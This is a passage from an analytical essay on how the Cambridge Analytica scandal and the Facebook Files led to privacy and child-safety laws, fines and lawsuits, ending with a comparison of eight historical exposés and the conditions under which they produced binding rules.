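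The *Guardian* published the central facts on December 11, 2015, reporting that Kogan had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users and that Cambridge Analytica was using it in American elections. The firm's client at the time was Senator Ted Cruz, then running for president, and other outlets treated the story as news about his campaign. *Ted Cruz's Secret Weapon* (Leswing, 2015), in *Fortune*, presented Facebook likes as an unusual source of help for a candidate.

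Kogan also disputed the scale. According to The Intercept, he told the *Guardian* that his surveys had collected no more than "a couple of thousand responses" for any one client. Even if that had been true, it would have been misleading, because each response also brought in data about the respondent's friends.

Facebook could have settled whether the *Guardian*'s claims were true. Within days, Kogan and the firm both privately admitted to Facebook that he had handed over personality scores, and Facebook told them to delete the data. More than 30 Facebook employees, including senior managers, learned of the violation. But the company did not tell the affected users, and it kept telling investors only that data might be misused. In March 2017 it told reporters that its investigation had found nothing to suggest wrongdoing. No public authority had checked the *Guardian*'s claims, so reporters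 following them up had only the company's denial.

### What Wylie added

Christopher Wylie, a Canadian, was Cambridge Analytica's director of research until late 2014. Carole Cadwalladr of the *Observer*, the *Guardian*'s Sunday sister paper, spent a year persuading him to speak publicly, according to the *Columbia Journalism Review*. He had inside knowledge of the project and named the people who had run it. In *Written Statement to the United States Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Wylie (2018) said that the firm had spent about $1 million on collecting the data and had not checked whether Kogan was allowed to sell it. Steve Bannon, later Trump's chief strategist, had overseen the work.

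By then Trump was president. A technique that had looked like a curiosity in an early primary now seemed to explain an election result that had shocked much of the press. CJR's *The media today* (2018) noted that Facebook was also under attack over fake news and Russian interference. Many people were already suspicious of Facebook, as readers of *The Jungle* had been of the meatpackers.

On Friday, March 16, knowing that the *New York Times* and the *Observer* were about to publish, Facebook confirmed the main point of their stories by announcing that it had learned in 2015 that Kogan had broken its rules. It also banned Wylie from its platform, which a British cabinet minister called outrageous. Wylie told senators that Facebook had threatened to sue the *Guardian*. General Motors had made a similar mistake in its treatment of Ralph Nader. Facebook's shares fell by about 14 per cent in a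 week.

Three days after the announcement, Britain's Channel 4 News showed undercover film of the firm's chief executive, Alexander Nix, suggesting ways to entrap politicians with bribes and women. The film gave the public an obvious person to blame for the scandal, although it had nothing to do with Facebook data.

### How ordinary the methods were

Wylie said that Cambridge Analytica had looked for people's mental and emotional vulnerabilities and exploited them. The ICO spent more than two years investigating the firm, and tried to reconstruct its work from 42 laptops and computers, 31 servers and more than 300,000 documents.

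The ICO found that Cambridge Analytica's methods were mostly "well recognised processes using commonly available technology". The firm downloaded free, widely used software and tried different models to see which predicted best. It combined the Facebook data with voter files and consumer records bought from ordinary data brokers. Its predictions had some success with the people whose data it had used to build the models, but were probably much less accurate for anyone else. Its staff doubted the results and worried about what their bosses were telling the public. The firm had advertised that it held more than 5,000 pieces of information on each of 230 million American adults, which the ICO thought was probably an exaggeration.

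Academic experts already doubted that the firm's targeting worked. Eitan Hersh, a political scientist, told senators in May 2018 that it was "implausible" that the firm could target advertisements effectively by predicting personality from likes, as Tufts Now reported. Kogan also told senators that his work had "little to no use" for anyone who wanted to run targeted advertisements on Facebook (Broadband Breakfast's *Technologist at Heart of Cambridge Analytica Privacy Scandal Defends Himself Before Senate*), though he had an interest in playing down its value.

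The ICO could not determine which of Kogan's data Cambridge Analytica had used in which campaign, and it did not study how voters responded, so its finding doesn't prove that the advertisements had no effect. But nobody has produced evidence that they worked. Cambridge Analytica's salesmen had spent years boasting of their power over voters, and the journalists who exposed the firm partly believed them.

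The ICO also concluded that Kogan's data could not have played a part in Britain's 2016 vote to leave the European Union, because the data he sold covered American voters. The firm had done only a little work on UK Independence Party membership records. Some newspapers reported this as a general acquittal. Byline Times (2020) objected that the ICO's account was a letter of limited scope, and that informed critics had never alleged such a connection. The first objection is fair, but the second is too generous to the critics, since CJR had said the firm had worked on campaigns supporting both Trump and Brexit.

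### What the scandal caused

The scandal did the clearest damage to Cambridge Analytica, which closed in May 2018. Nix accepted a seven-year ban on running British companies. The ICO fined Facebook £500,000, the maximum under the old British law. The ICO had opened its investigation in 2017, before Wylie spoke publicly, but he and the newspapers gave it far more information.

The scandal also changed the data protection bill that the British Parliament was considering to accompany the GDPR. In March 2018 the Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, had to wait several days for a warrant to search the firm's London offices. Ministers then added powers to the bill for the regulator to demand information quickly and inspect premises without notice, and made it a crime to destroy evidence the regulator had asked for.

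In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, imposed the largest penalty. The FTC (2019) announced that July that Facebook would pay $5 billion, almost 20 times the previous record for a privacy case anywhere. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deception, but it can fine one for breaking an earlier order. In 2011 it had accused Facebook of letting friends' apps see information that users had restricted to their friends, and Facebook had settled by agreeing to an order that became final in 2012.

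According to the FTC, Facebook dropped a warning about this kind of sharing from its main privacy page four months after the 2012 order took effect. The agency therefore already knew about the practice at the centre of the scandal and had failed to stop it. The FTC could not have imposed such a penalty without the order, and it probably would not have investigated if the scandal had not happened.

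The settlement also bound Facebook to a new 20-year order. The company had to set up an independent privacy committee on its board and review the privacy risks of every new product. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had to certify compliance personally. The FTC's two Democratic commissioners voted against the deal, partly because it left the company's targeted advertising business intact. The penalty equaled a little more than a month of Facebook's 2018 revenue. Facebook paid the SEC another $100 million for misleading investors, and in 2022 its owner, Meta, agreed to pay $725 million to settle a lawsuit by users.

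None of this bound any other company. Facebook was also under less pressure than the meatpackers of 1906 to accept regulation, because its users stayed. More than 2.3 billion people used it every month in early 2019.

### The researchers who lost access

Facebook's response hurt academics who had done nothing wrong. It had already closed the route that Kogan used, so in April 2018 it restricted other ways of collecting data from its pages, groups and events. Academics had used these methods to study political advertising and false news, and many protested that month that Facebook was using the scandal to escape scrutiny.

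As a replacement, Facebook offered a partnership that would give approved researchers data under strict privacy controls. The first large dataset arrived almost two years later, and in 2021 the company admitted that the data had left out about half of its American users. In August of that year, it shut down the accounts of New York University researchers who were collecting political advertisements from volunteers' browsers. Facebook said the FTC's order required the shutdown, but the FTC publicly denied this.

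Researchers' access to data posed a real privacy risk, since Kogan had also been an academic with an app. But a rule that shuts out all researchers makes future exposés harder to write. The EU's Digital Services Act now requires the largest platforms to give approved researchers access to data, and the detailed rules took effect in October 2025.

### California's law

Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco property developer, paid for most of the campaign for a California privacy law. He was worried about how much technology companies knew about people, and in 2017 he filed a ballot initiative, which lets Californians pass a law without the legislature. Facebook, Google and several telephone and cable companies each gave $200,000 to a campaign against it.

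The scandal broke while Mactaggart's workers were collecting signatures, and campaigners later said it made their job easier. In April 2018 Facebook said it would stop funding the opposition. Mactaggart submitted about 629,000 signatures, far more than he needed.

California legislators cannot easily amend a law that voters have passed, so the companies preferred a law passed by the legislature. Mactaggart offered to withdraw his initiative if the legislature passed an acceptable bill by June 28, the last day he could withdraw it. Legislators rewrote a stalled 2017 privacy bill in about a week, both chambers passed it unanimously, and the governor signed it on June 28. The fixed date meant that delay would leave the reform's opponents worse off, as it had when the NSA's phone records power was due to expire in 2015.

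The California Consumer Privacy Act let people find out what a company had collected about them, have it deleted and forbid its sale. Its text mentions Cambridge Analytica, but the initiative and its deadline did more to produce the law. The scandal probably helped most by making opposition embarrassing for Facebook. In 2020 voters passed a second initiative from Mactaggart, which strengthened the act and created a state privacy agency. A 2023 law lets Californians use a single request to have every registered data broker delete their information. Brokers have had to honour these requests since August 2026.

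### Europe, the other states and Congress

The scandal played no part in creating the GDPR, which the European Commission proposed in January 2012 and the EU adopted in April 2016, with a two-year delay before it applied. The law allows fines of up to 4 per cent of a company's worldwide revenue, which for Facebook in 2018 would have been about $2.2 billion. It became famous because it took effect soon after the scandal, and Facebook's £500,000 fine in Britain showed why regulators had wanted larger penalties.

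Culpepper and colleagues cite California's law and two later EU laws on technology companies as signs that governments have begun to challenge the industry since the scandal. The laws did come after the scandal, but their timing is only weak evidence that it caused them.

At least nineteen U.S. states had passed general privacy laws by 2026. Virginia was the second, in 2021, and most of the others followed its version, which is easier on companies than California's. Companies had learned from California to propose their own bills, and Reuters reported that an Amazon lobbyist had supplied the first draft of Virginia's.

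Both Republicans and Democrats in Washington called for action. Zuckerberg testified for about ten hours over two days in April 2018. The following month, Senator Chuck Grassley, the Republican who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, said that the story had "forced both the public and lawmakers to confront" the companies' use of data (Grassley, 2018, *Prepared Statement by Senator Chuck Grassley of Iowa*). But Congress had no agreed bill, and only a year earlier it had repealed rules that would have limited how internet providers used their customers' data.

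Two disputes have blocked every serious attempt to pass a federal privacy law since. Republicans and the industry want a federal law to override state laws, and Democrats want people to be able to sue. In July 2022 a compromise passed a House committee by 53 votes to 2, but Speaker Nancy Pelosi, a Californian, did not bring it to a vote of the full House because it would have weakened California's law. A second compromise collapsed in June 2024, when the committee cancelled its session on the bill minutes before it was due to start. By late 2026 Congress still had not passed a general privacy law, though in 2024 it banned data brokers from selling Americans' sensitive data to hostile countries.

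California's success made a federal law harder to pass in one respect, because Californians now had protections to lose. It also gave companies a reason to want a federal law, since they would rather follow one national law than many different ones, but neither side has wanted one enough to accept the other's terms.

### What reading about the scandal does to opinion

Politicians in 2018 assumed that the scandal had turned the public towards regulation. Culpepper and colleagues tested its effect on public opinion five years later with a survey experiment in France, Germany, Britain and the United States. In March 2023 the polling company YouGov questioned people about their politics and their views on technology companies. Ten days later it invited them back and randomly gave each person one of two articles. One, based on real press coverage, described the Cambridge Analytica scandal and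 the lawsuits that followed. The other was a neutral piece about an ordinary business, such as Office Depot in the United States or Carrefour in France. Both rounds were completed by 3,986 people.

Support for regulation was the average of respondents' answers to four questions on a five-point scale, including whether government should regulate technology companies more even if that meant fewer inventions. Respondents also rated how much the issue mattered to them personally, which political scientists call its salience.

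| Outcome (five-point scale) | Effect of the scandal article |
|---|---|
| Support for regulation, United States | +0.32 |
| Support for regulation, Britain | +0.10 |
| Salience, all four countries | +0.44 |
| Anger, all four countries | +1.58 |

Support rose in every country. The researchers had not expected it to rise in the United States, the home of the largest technology companies, but the effect there was significantly larger than in Britain. People on the left and right responded alike. Among centrists and conservatives who read the scandal article, the share who strongly supported regulation rose from 36 per cent in the first round to 50 per cent in the second. Among progressives it rose from 53 to 63 per cent. Culpepper and colleagues do not compare these increases with the change among those who read the other article, so some of the rise could have another cause.

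The researchers think that anger explains nearly all of this. The article made readers much angrier, and angrier people wanted more regulation, cared more about the issue and were more willing to act on it. The article had more effect on people who had not already been angry with technology companies (0.32) than on those who had (0.13), so it did more than stir up existing critics. The effect on critics may also have been smaller because they had less room to move up the scale.

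The estimate that anger accounts for more than 99 per cent of the effect is doubtful. The article raised anger by 1.58 points, and each extra point of anger was associated with 0.194 more points of salience. The product, 0.31, is only about 70 per cent of the total rise in salience of 0.44, though different statistical adjustments in the two calculations could explain the gap. The researchers also assigned the articles at random, but not the anger. Readers who learned more from the article may have become both angrier and keener on regulation, in which case the estimate attributes some of the effect of the information to anger.

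People also said they were more likely to sign a petition, contact a representative, join a protest or look for information about technology policy. The increase was statistically significant in Germany and the United States but not in Britain or France, and these were stated intentions, which are much easier to express than to carry out.

The article used in the experiment mentioned that Facebook had escaped legal liability, which the researchers acknowledge may have affected the answers. Readers who think a company got away with something have an extra reason to want new rules, and the first reports in 2018 could not have included this information. On the other hand, many participants must have heard of the scandal before, so the experiment may understate how the news affected people who were learning of it for the first time.

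The participants read one article, with no reply from Facebook and no other news story alongside it. Nobody questioned them again, so the experiment cannot show whether the effect would have lasted a month, let alone the four years between Wylie's interview and the House committee's vote on a privacy bill.

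## The Facebook Files and laws to protect children online

Facebook faced a second large exposé in September 2021, three and a half years after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, when the *Wall Street Journal* began publishing the Facebook Files. The articles were based on internal documents that a former employee, Frances Haugen, had copied. Politicians reacted most strongly to Facebook's research in which teenage girls said that Instagram, which the company owns, made them feel worse about their bodies. Two senators introduced a bill to protect children online within five months, but Congress had still not passed it in November 2026. The company's internal research had more effect in court. In August 2026 Meta, the name Facebook's parent company has used since October 2021, agreed to pay the states up to $17 billion and change its apps for teenagers.

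### What Haugen released

Haugen joined Facebook in 2019 as a product manager on the team that dealt with election misinformation and similar problems. Before leaving in May 2021, she copied tens of thousands of pages, according to CNN's *Facebook whistleblower testifies company 'is operating in the shadows'*. Her lawyers filed at least eight complaints with the Securities and Exchange Commission, arguing that Facebook had misled investors. Federal law protects people who make such reports. The commission does not appear to have brought a case on her complaints.

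The *Journal*'s first articles did not name Frances Haugen. She revealed her identity on *60 Minutes* on October 3 and testified before a Senate subcommittee two days later. Later that month a group of other news organisations began publishing stories from the same files, which kept the files in the news for about two months.

The first article described a programme called cross-check, which shielded millions of celebrities, politicians and other prominent users from the normal enforcement of Facebook's rules. In 2019, for example, the footballer Neymar posted intimate pictures of a woman who had accused him of rape, and about 56 million people saw them before Facebook took them down. Another article described a 2018 change to the news feed that gave more weight to posts that drew comments and shares. Facebook said the change would bring friends and family closer together, but its own researchers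 warned that it rewarded angry posts.

Haugen told senators that ranking posts by the reactions they were likely to draw was dangerous, and that Facebook's research showed the company could not reliably find the harmful posts it was promoting, according to a transcript from CNN (2021). Her first proposed remedy, in *Statement of Frances Haugen* (Haugen, 2021), was to give outside researchers full access to the company's data, because "only Facebook gets to look under the hood". Legislators in Washington mostly took up the research on children instead. Many more voters have children than feel wronged by the privileges Facebook gave celebrities such as Neymar, and readers of *The Jungle* had likewise cared more about the safety of their meat than about the packinghouse workers.

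### What the slides showed

The most quoted sentence in the files came from a 2019 slide: "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls". Raychoudhury (2021), Facebook's head of research, pointed out in *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram* that the figure covered only girls who had said they were struggling with body image. Of those girls, 22 per cent said Instagram made them feel better and 45.5 per cent said it made no difference. On the other eleven problems in the survey, including loneliness and anxiety, more of the affected girls said Instagram helped than said it hurt.

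Some of the findings were also based on very few people. The slide's claim that teenagers blamed Instagram for anxiety and depression came from focus groups of 40 users who already had such problems. The widely reported figure of 30 per cent of girls feeling worse about their bodies came from 150 respondents, according to Michigan Public (2021). The *Journal* also reported that, among teenagers with suicidal thoughts, 13 per cent of British users and 6 per cent of Americans traced them to Instagram. Facebook replied that this was about 1 per cent of the roughly 2,600 teenagers surveyed, which would be a few dozen people at most.

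Facebook was right about the wording and the samples, but its defence also relied on the girls' opinions. Raychoudhury noted that the research did not measure cause and effect, so those opinions cannot prove that Instagram either helped or harmed them. Even on Facebook's reading, 12 per cent of the girls who had felt anxious said the app made it worse, which would be a great many people on a service of that size.

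The slides were better evidence of what the company knew. In March 2021 Mark Zuckerberg had told a House committee that using social apps to connect with other people could benefit mental health. That August, two senators asked Facebook for its research on children, and its reply left these studies out. The company had told the public only the encouraging part of mixed evidence. Lawyers could pursue that as deception without proving that Instagram had caused an epidemic of depression.

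### Whether social media harms teenagers

Researchers outside the company still disagree about whether social media harms adolescents. Candice Odgers, a psychologist who has studied about 2,100 adolescents, told Michigan Public that decades of large studies on young people and media had found few correlations. In 2023 a committee of the U.S. National Academies concluded that the research did not show that social media changed adolescent health across the whole population.

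On the other side, the psychologists Jean Twenge and Jonathan Haidt argue that teenage depression began to climb in the early 2010s, when smartphones and social media spread. In *Facebook Knew for 1 1/2 years Instagram Is Bad for Teens* (2021), Snopes reported a researcher's argument that outside studies supported the leaked findings on body image, since even taking a selfie to post later made girls feel worse about how they looked. Some of the best evidence on causation came in 2022 from the economist Luca Braghieri and two colleagues. They compared American colleges that gained access to Facebook at different times after 2004 and found that students' mental health worsened after it arrived. But their study covered college students using an early version of Facebook on computers.

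The disagreement is partly about averages, because an app could seriously harm a few teenagers without affecting most, and a study of the average user would then find almost no effect. The direction of causation is also hard to establish. According to PhoneArena's *Particular Instagram users might be at risk because of personalized experiences*, a later internal Meta study found that mature, risky or harmful content made up 27 per cent of what teenagers with a negative view of themselves saw, compared with 13.6 per cent for others. Meta replied that unhappy teenagers may look for such content.

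Meta also points out that the share of Americans aged 12 to 17 who had a major depressive episode in the past year fell from 20.8 per cent in 2021 to 15.4 per cent in 2024. That fall is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the case against social media, though the pandemic may have raised the 2021 figure. Facebook's control of the data has helped keep open the question of whether social media harms teenagers, and Haugen's files could not settle it because they contained mostly surveys.

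### Britain and the European Union

Britain's government had published a draft Online Safety Bill in May 2021, four months before the leak. The draft already gave platforms a legal duty to protect users, with extra duties towards children, and let the communications regulator, Ofcom, fine companies up to 10 per cent of worldwide revenue. Haugen testified to the parliamentary committee examining the draft on October 25. Under the draft, managers could not be prosecuted for withholding information from Ofcom until two years after the bill became law. The revised bill of March 2022 cut this delay to two months and made destroying evidence a crime. These changes fit what Haugen had said about secrecy, but the committee had also heard from many other witnesses.

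The death of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old who had seen many posts about suicide and self-harm on Instagram and Pinterest, probably had more influence on the parts of the bill about children. In September 2022 a coroner found that such posts had contributed to her death. In January 2023 Conservative backbenchers forced ministers to extend criminal liability to managers who persistently ignored duties to protect children. The Online Safety Act became law that October, and Ofcom began enforcing its main child protection rules in July 2025.

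The European Commission's December 2020 proposal for the Digital Services Act already required the largest platforms to assess the risks they created, hire independent auditors and give researchers data. Haugen spoke to the European Parliament in November 2021, while it was still amending the text. The final law, adopted in October 2022, added a ban on advertising to children based on profiles of their behaviour. Members of the Parliament had called for limits on targeted advertising before the leak, so she probably strengthened their position without giving them the idea. In May 2024 the Commission opened an investigation into whether Facebook and Instagram encourage addictive behaviour in children.

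### The Kids Online Safety Act

Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had asked for Facebook's research and led the subcommittee that heard Haugen. In February 2022 they introduced the Kids Online Safety Act. Its central provision, a duty of care, would require platforms to take reasonable care that their features do not contribute to harms to minors such as eating disorders, suicidal behaviour and sexual exploitation. The Senate passed it by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but House leaders, who said they were worried about free speech, did not bring it to a vote.

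On June 29, 2026, the House passed its own package, 267 to 117. It left out the duty of care (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). Platforms would instead need reasonable policies for dealing with listed harms. Blackburn and Blumenthal said they would not support a law without the duty. A Senate committee approved their version on August 5. On September 30, Blumenthal asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, but Senator Rand Paul objected, which was enough to block it (Biometric Update, *KOSA stalls in Senate as age assurance moves into online safety debate*).

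Paul argues that platforms would delete lawful material to avoid being sued. The American Civil Liberties Union opposes both bills on free speech grounds. Senator Edward Markey voted for the Senate bill in committee but fears that officials could use it against gay and transgender teenagers. The objection is serious because a company required to prevent depression may find it easiest to hide every discussion of it. Supporters answer that the duty applies to design features such as endless feeds.

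Parents of children who died have campaigned for the bill with unusual persistence. Tammy Rodriguez, whose daughter Selena died in 2021 aged 11, told Connecticut Public's *After settlement, CT mom pushes Congress to take up online safety* (2026) that companies do not make such changes "unless they're forced to do it". These families gave the issue identifiable victims, which the campaign for a general privacy law never had. But no existing law will lapse if Congress does nothing, whereas the phone records power lapsed in 2015. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, it will die and its supporters will have to start again. Attorneys general from 45 states and territories urged Congress on November 3 to pass the Senate version, which would let states keep stronger rules, according to Biometric Update's *45 attorneys general back KOSA as age verification question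 remains open*.

### State laws and the courts

Several states passed their own laws while Congress debated. In September 2022, California passed a law on designing online services for children, modelled on a British code that predated the leak. Utah, Arkansas, Ohio and others restricted children's accounts, often by requiring a parent's permission. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and Google, challenged many of these laws under the First Amendment, which protects free speech.

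Federal judges blocked California's design law in 2023 and again in 2025, and struck down the laws in Arkansas and Ohio. In August 2025 the Supreme Court let Mississippi enforce a similar law while a challenge continued, though Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that it was probably unconstitutional. Rules about product design have done somewhat better. In September 2025 a federal appeals court let California restrict personalised feeds for minors who lack a parent's consent, but blocked a rule requiring platforms to hide like counts from minors by default.

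### The documents in court

A group of state attorneys general opened an investigation into Instagram in November 2021 (Fitton, 2022). Dozens of states sued Meta in 2023, alleging that it had designed its apps to hook children, collected data from users under 13 without their parents' consent, and played down its own research findings. The lawsuits produced stronger evidence than the leak, as earlier lawsuits against the tobacco companies had.

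A filing that became public in November 2025 described Project Mercury, a study Meta had run in 2020. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta ended the project and says its method was flawed, partly because participants already believed Facebook was bad for them. Even so, the study came much closer to testing cause and effect than the surveys Haugen had released.

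The plaintiffs also had to get around Section 230, a provision of a 1996 law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post. They therefore sued over features such as autoplay and infinite scroll, which the companies had designed themselves. Several cases reached a verdict or settlement in 2026.

| Case | Result in 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Young woman known as Kaley, Los Angeles | Jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in March and awarded $6 million | Both companies are appealing |
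| New Mexico, child safety | Jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in March; judge added $567 million in August | Meta has said it will appeal |
| Breathitt County schools, Kentucky | Meta, Snap, TikTok's owner and Google settled for about $27 million | Settled before trial |
| State attorneys general, Oakland | Meta agreed in August to pay up to $17 billion over ten years | Settled during trial |

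The Los Angeles jury had to decide only whether the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in harming one 20-year-old, so its verdict is weak evidence about teenagers in general. Meta's share of the $6 million award is $4.2 million and Google's is $1.8 million, according to DT Next's *Changes to Facebook, Instagram are key part of Meta’s $17B settlement*. Those sums are trivial for either company, but thousands of similar suits are pending. The judge refused a new trial in June, and both companies appealed in July, according to Associated Press' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing a jury verdict* (2026).

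New Mexico's jury found 75,000 violations of consumer protection law and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each. The state relied on internal documents and testimony from former employees, according to ConsumerAffairs' *New Mexico court victory puts Meta under mounting legal pressure*. In the second phase, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance, a claim that states have also used against tobacco companies and polluters. He ordered limits on teenagers' use and controls on contact from adults. He also told Meta to keep its chatbots from romantic exchanges with children, according to *Meta ordered to pay $567 million in New Mexico* (Hay, Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026). But he said repeatedly that Section 230 and the First Amendment prevented him from ordering changes to Meta's algorithm, infinite scroll or autoplay, according to KANW's *New Mexico attorney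 general lauds ‘historic’ victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026). The two awards total $942 million, less than six days of Meta's 2025 profit.

The states' trial in Oakland ended on August 26, the day after the head of Instagram began testifying and before Zuckerberg could. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reported that the judge approved Meta's deal with 29 states that day. Under the settlement, users under 18 get a two-hour daily limit and a block between midnight and 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift. NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) reported that Meta must also hire an independent auditor and stop showing how many likes minors' posts receive. Internal documents in *Youth Online Harms and Project Daisy* (2023) show that Meta tested hiding like counts in 2019 to ease teenagers' anxiety and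 later made hiding them optional. As with tobacco billboards, the settlement included a restriction that a court had stopped a state from imposing by law.

The payment is small compared with Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. About $5 billion of the payment depends on the states reaching similar settlements with Snap, TikTok and YouTube, according to CNA's *Snap settles with two teens during trial*. The default daily limit falls to one hour if those companies accept similar rules, which Meta urged them to do. Like the meatpackers of 1906 and Philip Morris in 2009, Meta now has a commercial reason to want its rivals under the same rules.

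Meta and Snap settled the next Los Angeles case around the start of November, just before opening statements. HeadTopics' *Snap settles social media addiction trial days after Meta* notes that settling keeps executives off the witness stand and internal documents out of public view. If companies keep settling, the public will learn less from the remaining cases.

New Mexico won a much larger sum in a separate case about Facebook's promises on privacy, misinformation and hate speech. After the Cambridge Analytica scandal, Facebook promised to tell users when apps misused their data, but did so for two apps out of thousands, according to *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026). In October 2026 a judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion, and Meta said it would appeal.

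### Later insiders

Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Facebook, told the Senate in November 2023 that he had warned Zuckerberg about Instagram two years earlier. In a company survey, about one in eight users aged 13 to 15 had reported unwanted sexual advances in the previous week. In 2025 he helped test Instagram's safety tools for teenagers, and Fairplay's *Teen Accounts Broken Promises* (2025), which published the results, called the company's new measures "woefully ineffective". Meta called the report "misleading, dangerously speculative", according to Value the Markets' *Instagram's 'deliberate design choices' make it unsafe for teens despite Meta promises*.

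Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director, published a memoir, *Careless People*, in March 2025. Meta obtained an arbitrator's order barring her from promoting it, but it became a best-seller. In April she told senators that the company had identified teenagers who felt worthless so that advertisers could reach them, which Meta denied. In September two former researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified that Meta had suppressed evidence of harm to children using its virtual reality headsets. Meta rejected their account and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on such subjects since 2022.

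The researchers' complaint suggests that Haugen's leak had a harmful side effect. They said that after the leak, Meta's lawyers began screening sensitive research and sometimes told staff not to collect evidence. A company that fears another leak may stop doing research that could embarrass it, which leaves the next insider with less to reveal. In October 2025 a judge in Washington, D.C., ruled that Meta could not use legal privilege to withhold some of its lawyers' advice to researchers. The judge applied the same exception for crime and fraud that had opened the tobacco files.

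Repeated disclosures may also lose force with the public. Facebook paused work on a version of Instagram for children two weeks after the *Journal*'s series began, and Haugen's hearing led to a major bill. The hearings of 2023 and 2025 mostly gave senators another chance to call for that bill. Nobody seems to have measured the decline, though the smaller effect on already angry readers in the Cambridge Analytica experiment is consistent with one. Juries, however, have to decide what a company knew and when, and several employees who gave the same warning in different years are harder to dismiss than one.

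## What the eight cases share and where they differ

*The Jungle* led to an act of Congress in under five months. Congress has passed nothing in response to the Facebook Files, though they helped shape a British law and a large American settlement. The table compares the eight cases on points that might explain such differences. Times run from publication to each result, and some of the results would probably have happened without the exposé.

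| Case | Harm already occurring? | Clear wrongdoer? | Did a law already forbid it? | Who confirmed it? | Bill ready? | Main binding result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Jungle*, 1906 | Yes | Chicago packers | Mostly not | President's investigators | Food yes, meat no | Meat Inspection Act | Under 5 months |
| *Silent Spring*, 1962 | To wildlife; uncertain for people | No | No | President's scientists, in part | No | 1964 amendment; DDT ban | 20 months; almost 10 years |
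| *Unsafe at Any Speed*, 1965 | Yes | General Motors, after the detectives | No | GM, but only the spying | Nearly | Car safety act | 9 months |
| Tobacco papers, 1994 | Yes | Cigarette companies | Fraud yes, sales no | Courts | No | Settlements; 2009 act | 4½ years; 15 years |
| Snowden, 2013 | Yes | NSA | Disputed | Government and its reviewers | No, but the old law was expiring | USA FREEDOM Act | 2 years |
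| Theranos, 2015 | Yes | Theranos and its leaders | Yes | Inspectors, then juries | FDA plan only | Loss of licence; convictions | 9 months; 6 years |
| Cambridge Analytica, 2018 | Data taken; effect on votes unproven | The firm and Facebook | In part | Facebook, then regulators | California yes, Congress no | California privacy act; FTC order | 3 months; 16 months |
| Facebook Files, 2021 | Disputed | Meta | Deception, yes | Juries, mostly from later evidence | Britain and EU yes, Congress no | British act; settlement with states | 2 years; 5 years |

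Existing law seems to have influenced the kind of response each scandal produced. When the law allowed the conduct, as with meat, pesticides and car design, the government eventually wrote rules for a whole industry. When the law already forbade it, as with Theranos, the authorities punished the company and did not change the rules. Tobacco and social media fall in between, because selling the product was legal but deceiving people about it was not, and state lawyers won settlements over the deception. This is a problem for reformers, because illegal conduct makes a stronger scandal but also lets officials respond by enforcing existing law instead of passing a new one.

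### Four proposed conditions

The cases suggest four conditions that might help an exposé lead to a binding rule: an official body confirms its claims, a bill is ready, someone in office sponsors it, and the industry makes a mistake that turns a complaint into a scandal.

Official confirmation comes closest to being common to all eight cases. Officials often confirmed much less than the exposé had claimed, but partial confirmation was usually enough to keep the issue alive. *Unsafe at Any Speed* fits worst, because no public body had confirmed Nader's charge against the Corvair when Congress acted, and the government's own tests later contradicted it. But the number of road deaths was already undisputed, so the car companies could not deny the harm. Confirmation probably matters most when the accused can plausibly say that nothing happened. It is not sufficient, since inspectors confirmed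 the most serious allegations against Theranos within three months and no lasting rule followed.

*The Jungle* is the worst fit for the idea that a bill must be ready before the scandal, because Senator Beveridge started drafting his after he read the novel. But his bill extended an existing inspection service, and the first car standards likewise drew on a list the government had written for its own purchases. A remedy that officials already know how to run may be more useful than a finished bill.

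The EU's data protection law is the best example of a bill that was ready when a scandal broke. Pepper Culpepper, who has studied corporate scandals with Taeku Lee, told Grossmann (2026), in *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy?*, that company lobbyists were weakening the bill by amendment when Snowden's files came out in June 2013. The public was suddenly angry, and European politicians, who already had the bill in front of them, made it much tougher. The Obama administration had no privacy bill ready. By the time it proposed one, it had consulted the technology companies so closely that privacy campaigners disliked the result, and the proposal died.

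Having a sponsor in office explains little about which cases succeeded, because nearly every case had one. The Facebook Files are the clearest case of a sponsor not being enough, since Senators Blackburn and Blumenthal have sponsored their bill for almost five years and it is still not law. California's privacy act became law even though it began with a property developer who held no office.

General Motors is the obvious example of a company that turned a complaint into a scandal, by hiring detectives to investigate its critic. *The Jungle* again fits worst. The packers denied the charges and lobbied Congress, as any accused industry would, but did nothing comparable. This condition is also too easy to satisfy in hindsight, because every accused company responds somehow, and almost any response looks like a blunder once a scandal has broken.

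The Jungle, the most famous exposé, therefore fits two of the four conditions poorly. But as in several of the other cases with quick results, delay hurt the opponents of reform. The packers were losing customers every week. The NSA's supporters in Congress would have lost all of Section 215, and technology companies in California faced a ballot initiative that legislators could not easily amend. By contrast, laboratories and social media companies lost nothing when Congress let a bill die. The car law is an exception among the quick results, because delay would have done the manufacturers little harm beyond more bad headlines.

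### Harm that had not yet happened

None of the eight exposés led to a rule against a harm that was still entirely in the future. The DDT ban came closest, but Ruckelshaus could point to existing damage to wildlife as well as a possible risk of cancer in people. He could act on the cancer risk despite the uncertainty because the 1964 amendment had made manufacturers responsible for answering serious doubts about safety. Few laws put the burden of proof on manufacturers.

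After the thalidomide story broke in 1962, Congress passed a drug law that protected Americans from a harm that had mostly happened abroad. A danger that has already hurt people in another country is much easier to explain than one that has not yet hurt anyone.

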